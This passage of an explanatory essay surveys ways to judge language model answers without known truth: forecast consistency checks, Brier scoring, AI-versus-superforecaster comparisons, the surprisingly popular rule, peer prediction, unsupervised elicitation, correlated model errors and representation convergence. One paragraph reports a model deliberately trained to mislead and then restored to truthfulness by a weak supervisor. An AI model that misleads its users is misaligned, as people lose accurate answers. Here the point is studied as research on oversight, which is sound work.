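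Fluri and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail on the original criminal record but granted it when the researchers made the record worse. We can see that something is wrong without knowing who deserves bail, as long as we accept the moral principle that a worse record shouldn't help a suspect. A check on moral answers can be no more secure than the principle it relies on, though few people would dispute this one.

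### Consistency and accuracy

If consistent models are also accurate, researchers can estimate accuracy long before the outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten rules and a range of models. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the rule about opposites in 58% of cases drawn from forecasting websites. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite was enough to count as a violation. The model broke the rule from the World Cup example in 24% of cases.

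Models that broke fewer rules generally made better forecasts, but the correlation varied by rule. Under one rule, the chance of an event times the chance of a second event given the first must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from the websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the relationship arises because better models are better at both following the rules and forecasting.

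Andrews and Sarkar found a similar relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and forecasting error. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per $1 ticket for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while accuracy varied much less. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would distort their accuracy scores.

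Potash found that, within each model, less consistent answers tended to be further from the truth, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this is automatic, because if two ways of getting a number disagree, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the calculated answer was closer to the truth in 64% of the most inconsistent cases, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error.

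Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, even if consistent models tend to be accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts so that they obeyed particular rules more closely, but the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 work out the opposite of each question before answering. This reduced violations of the rule about opposites from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rule about rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) has the more modest aim of imposing consistency without making forecasts less accurate.

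Forecasts can be consistent and still worthless. A program that answers 50% to every question passes the checks that the probabilities of opposite outcomes sum to 100% and that rewording a question doesn't change the answer. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss, can be made against these forecasts. Coherence checks can still expose careless forecasting. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less coherent, and asking all 14 questions about a stock at once made them almost perfectly coherent.

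### Scoring a forecast when the answer arrives

Paleka and colleagues also prepared 3,000 checks on questions that will have answers by 2028. Anyone can use them today to test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, and then score the forecasts for accuracy in 2028.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives Brazil a 20% chance of winning the World Cup gets (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if Brazil loses and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it wins. One score says little, so researchers average over many questions. If an event's true chance is q and someone forecasts p, the score to expect is

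q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part comes from the event's unpredictability. The second is zero only if p equals q, so a forecaster who believes the chance is q can't expect to score better by exaggerating or hedging.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, but doesn't help people tell wet days from dry ones. A second forecaster says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. This forecaster is also calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the first (lower is better).

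| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.25 |
| 90% on half the days, 10% on the rest | 0.09 |
| 100% and 0% on those same days | 0.10 |

The last forecaster distinguishes wet days from dry ones as well as the previous one but is overconfident, which worsens its score by 0.01. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits the meteorologist Allan Murphy with separating the score into three components in 1973: the unpredictability of the events (0.25 here), the penalty for poor calibration, and the credit for telling cases apart (0.16 for the last two forecasters).

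### Models against expert forecasters

ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

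Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update. Some questions also included the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown, so a good score might mean only that the model had copied the market's forecast.

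Tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters and the best AI systems answer the same new questions, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. On a scale where zero means equal performance and negative scores mean the humans did better, the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 result is a statistically significant win for the humans, although people took the top four individual places that summer.

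The questions used to test AI forecasters usually have answers within months, and success on them may not carry over to other kinds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters as good as the best humans on ordinary questions but sees open problems elsewhere. About a year earlier, models had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if one party wins an election. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI itself. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but AI then solved one.

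Causal questions are even harder to score, because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to study such questions. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, which gives them an answer key for questions about what would have happened.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

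For questions that no future event will settle, the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 using people's predictions of how others will answer. Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later turned this into a simple rule for a single question, which is to pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose researchers ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty-five percent say yes and 35% say no. The same people predict, on average, that only 25% will say no. "No" is surprisingly popular, because more people choose it than predicted, so the rule picks it over "yes" and gets the right answer, since the capital is Harrisburg.

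The rule works here because people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't. For example, 20% of people might say no if Philadelphia were the capital, and 35% if it weren't. People who are unsure predict something in between. If they give the second possibility a one-in-three chance on average, their average prediction is 20% + 15%/3 = 25%. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so 35% actually say no, and the true answer gets a larger share than predicted while the false one gets a smaller share.

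But a minority can be larger than expected without being better informed. If 4% of people think vaccines are unsafe and the public expects 2%, the rule picks "unsafe". The rule works only if the minority has better information and people's predictions reflect what others would say in each possible case. It isn't clear that there are two cases to distinguish for a question like whether Matisse was better than Picasso.

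Peer prediction rewards people for answers that help predict what others will answer. Two honest witnesses to a car accident give reports that help predict each other because both saw the same accident, whereas an invented report predicts little. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores language models this way. A model called the expert predicts one participant's answer to a question, then predicts it again given another participant's answer to the same question. The second participant gets credit if its answer improves the prediction. Unlike a judge model, the expert doesn't have to identify the right answer.

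The researchers also used such scores as rewards in training. A model with 8 billion weights, first trained to mislead, regained most of its lost truthfulness even when the expert supervising it had only 135 million weights. This is impressive for such a weak supervisor, but shared mistakes also make answers predictable. If both witnesses read the same false newspaper story, each one's report will still help predict the other's.

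### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for answers from a single model that predict one another. Suppose researchers have thousands of solutions to arithmetic problems and no record of which are correct. The model first labels every solution as right or wrong. A program then fixes contradictions, such as two solutions to the same problem that give different results but are both labeled "right". Next, the program splits the solutions into groups, trains the model on all groups but one, and has the model relabel the remaining group. It repeats this for each group over several rounds, which favors labels that predict one another.

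The repairs are essential. Without them, the model could label every solution "right", which is as predictable as labels can be.

Training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones in tests of truthfulness, mathematics and helpfulness. The method fails when the model doesn't already make the relevant distinction readily. For example, it won't discover that someone prefers poems that mention the sun, because other ways of sorting poems fit the model's existing patterns better. Long texts are also a problem because many examples have to fit into one prompt.

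*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the probability that the model assigns to all its answers taken together. In this theory, preferring coherent answers is like preferring a short explanation, where the pre-trained model determines what counts as short. This preference keeps training from fitting accidental patterns in a few examples. How well the approach works depends on how closely the pre-trained model matches the process that produced the data.

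So the method does draw on outside information, which reached the model through pre-training text. If most of that text treats a false claim as true, labeling the claim "true" may fit best with the other labels. The search may also find labels that match what people would accept rather than what is true, as seems possible for the truth probes that worked equally well on statements about Frodo.

### When many models agree

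Asking several models the same question is easy, but their answers may not be independent. Suppose each model is right about 80% of true-or-false questions, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and every model answers "true". How strongly their agreement supports that answer depends on where their answers come from.

| Models that answer "true" | Independent errors | Even odds that all rely on one source | All rely on one source |
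|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 82% | 80% |

The middle column contains a surprise. Ten models that agree are worse evidence than two, because ten independent models would rarely all agree, so unanimity suggests that they share a source. (It would be better evidence if only some of the models could share a source.)

The errors of real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. On one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the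 questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse partly because it included weak models, but the repeated wrong options show that the errors weren't independent, and cultural consensus theory assumes that they are.

When many models give the same answer and the answer key marks it wrong, the key may be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 on which all 37 models were marked wrong. Each of these questions had nine wrong options, so if the models had picked among them at random, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same option, and on six more 36 did. Either the models are making the same mistake or the recorded answer is wrong, and somebody has to work through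 the question to find out which.

### Do models converge on one map?

Agreement among models' internal states might be more informative than agreement among their answers. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, their internal states grow more alike, even if one learned from text and another from images, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by describing images, text and brain activity as projections of a common reality.

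One way to measure the similarity is to compare neighbors. If the three places closest to Dresden are Prague, Berlin and Warsaw in one model and Prague, Berlin and Vienna in another, the models share two of the three neighbors. Other measures compare the whole arrangement, including distances between things that are far apart.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that larger models have more layers to compare, so their scores, which use the best match between any two layers, can improve by chance. The researchers estimated this effect by shuffling which items belonged together and corrected for it. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes the result, larger models still agreed more about neighbors after the correction, but the growing agreement about the whole arrangement largely disappeared. The models would then be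 more like subway diagrams that agree about which stations are adjacent but not about the distances between them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend, because of how it handles the choice of the best-matching layers. They conclude that the question of whether the overall arrangements converge is still open.

Even full convergence would not prove that models represent a single underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to this inference because the models may only share a statistical picture of whatever produced their data. Two text models trained on the same web pages could share a map of those pages, including their mistakes. Agreement between a text model and an image model is better evidence, because a camera records light from a building regardless of what people have written about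 it. But people choose what to photograph and write the captions, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

Agreement between models can be useful evidence even when they were trained on the same text. Most models place Dresden in Germany because the people who wrote about it knew where it was. The agreement is evidence of what those people wrote, and its value as evidence of Dresden's location depends on how they learned it.

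### Coherent, widely shared and false

For much of the 20th century, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. The same view appeared in textbooks, where the explanations and treatments were consistent with each other. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was a major cause, and antibiotics cured many patients.

A model trained only on the textbooks of 1975 could have repeated their error about ulcers while passing every consistency check and agreeing with every other model trained on the same books. The surprisingly popular rule would have failed too, because hardly anyone knew better. Marshall and Warren found the error by examining stomach tissue. The kind of real-world evidence that can expose a shared error differs by subject.

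| Subject | What can expose a shared error | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Geography and natural science | Measurements, experiments and clinical trials | Cases that nobody can observe or reproduce |
| Programs and proofs | Running the program, checking every step | Whether the test or theorem is the one that people wanted |
| The future | The event itself | What would have happened otherwise |
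| The past | Newly found documents, objects and remains | Facts that left no trace |
| Customs and public opinion | Asking the people concerned | Whether the custom or opinion is a good one |
| Taste | Tasting the food, reading the poem | Whose reaction should count |
| Morals | Evidence about consequences, and the accounts of those affected | Which principle should decide |

An answer can mix several of these subjects, as advice to confess an old affair does. Outside evidence then settles only part of the answer, and having more models repeat the advice doesn't settle the rest.
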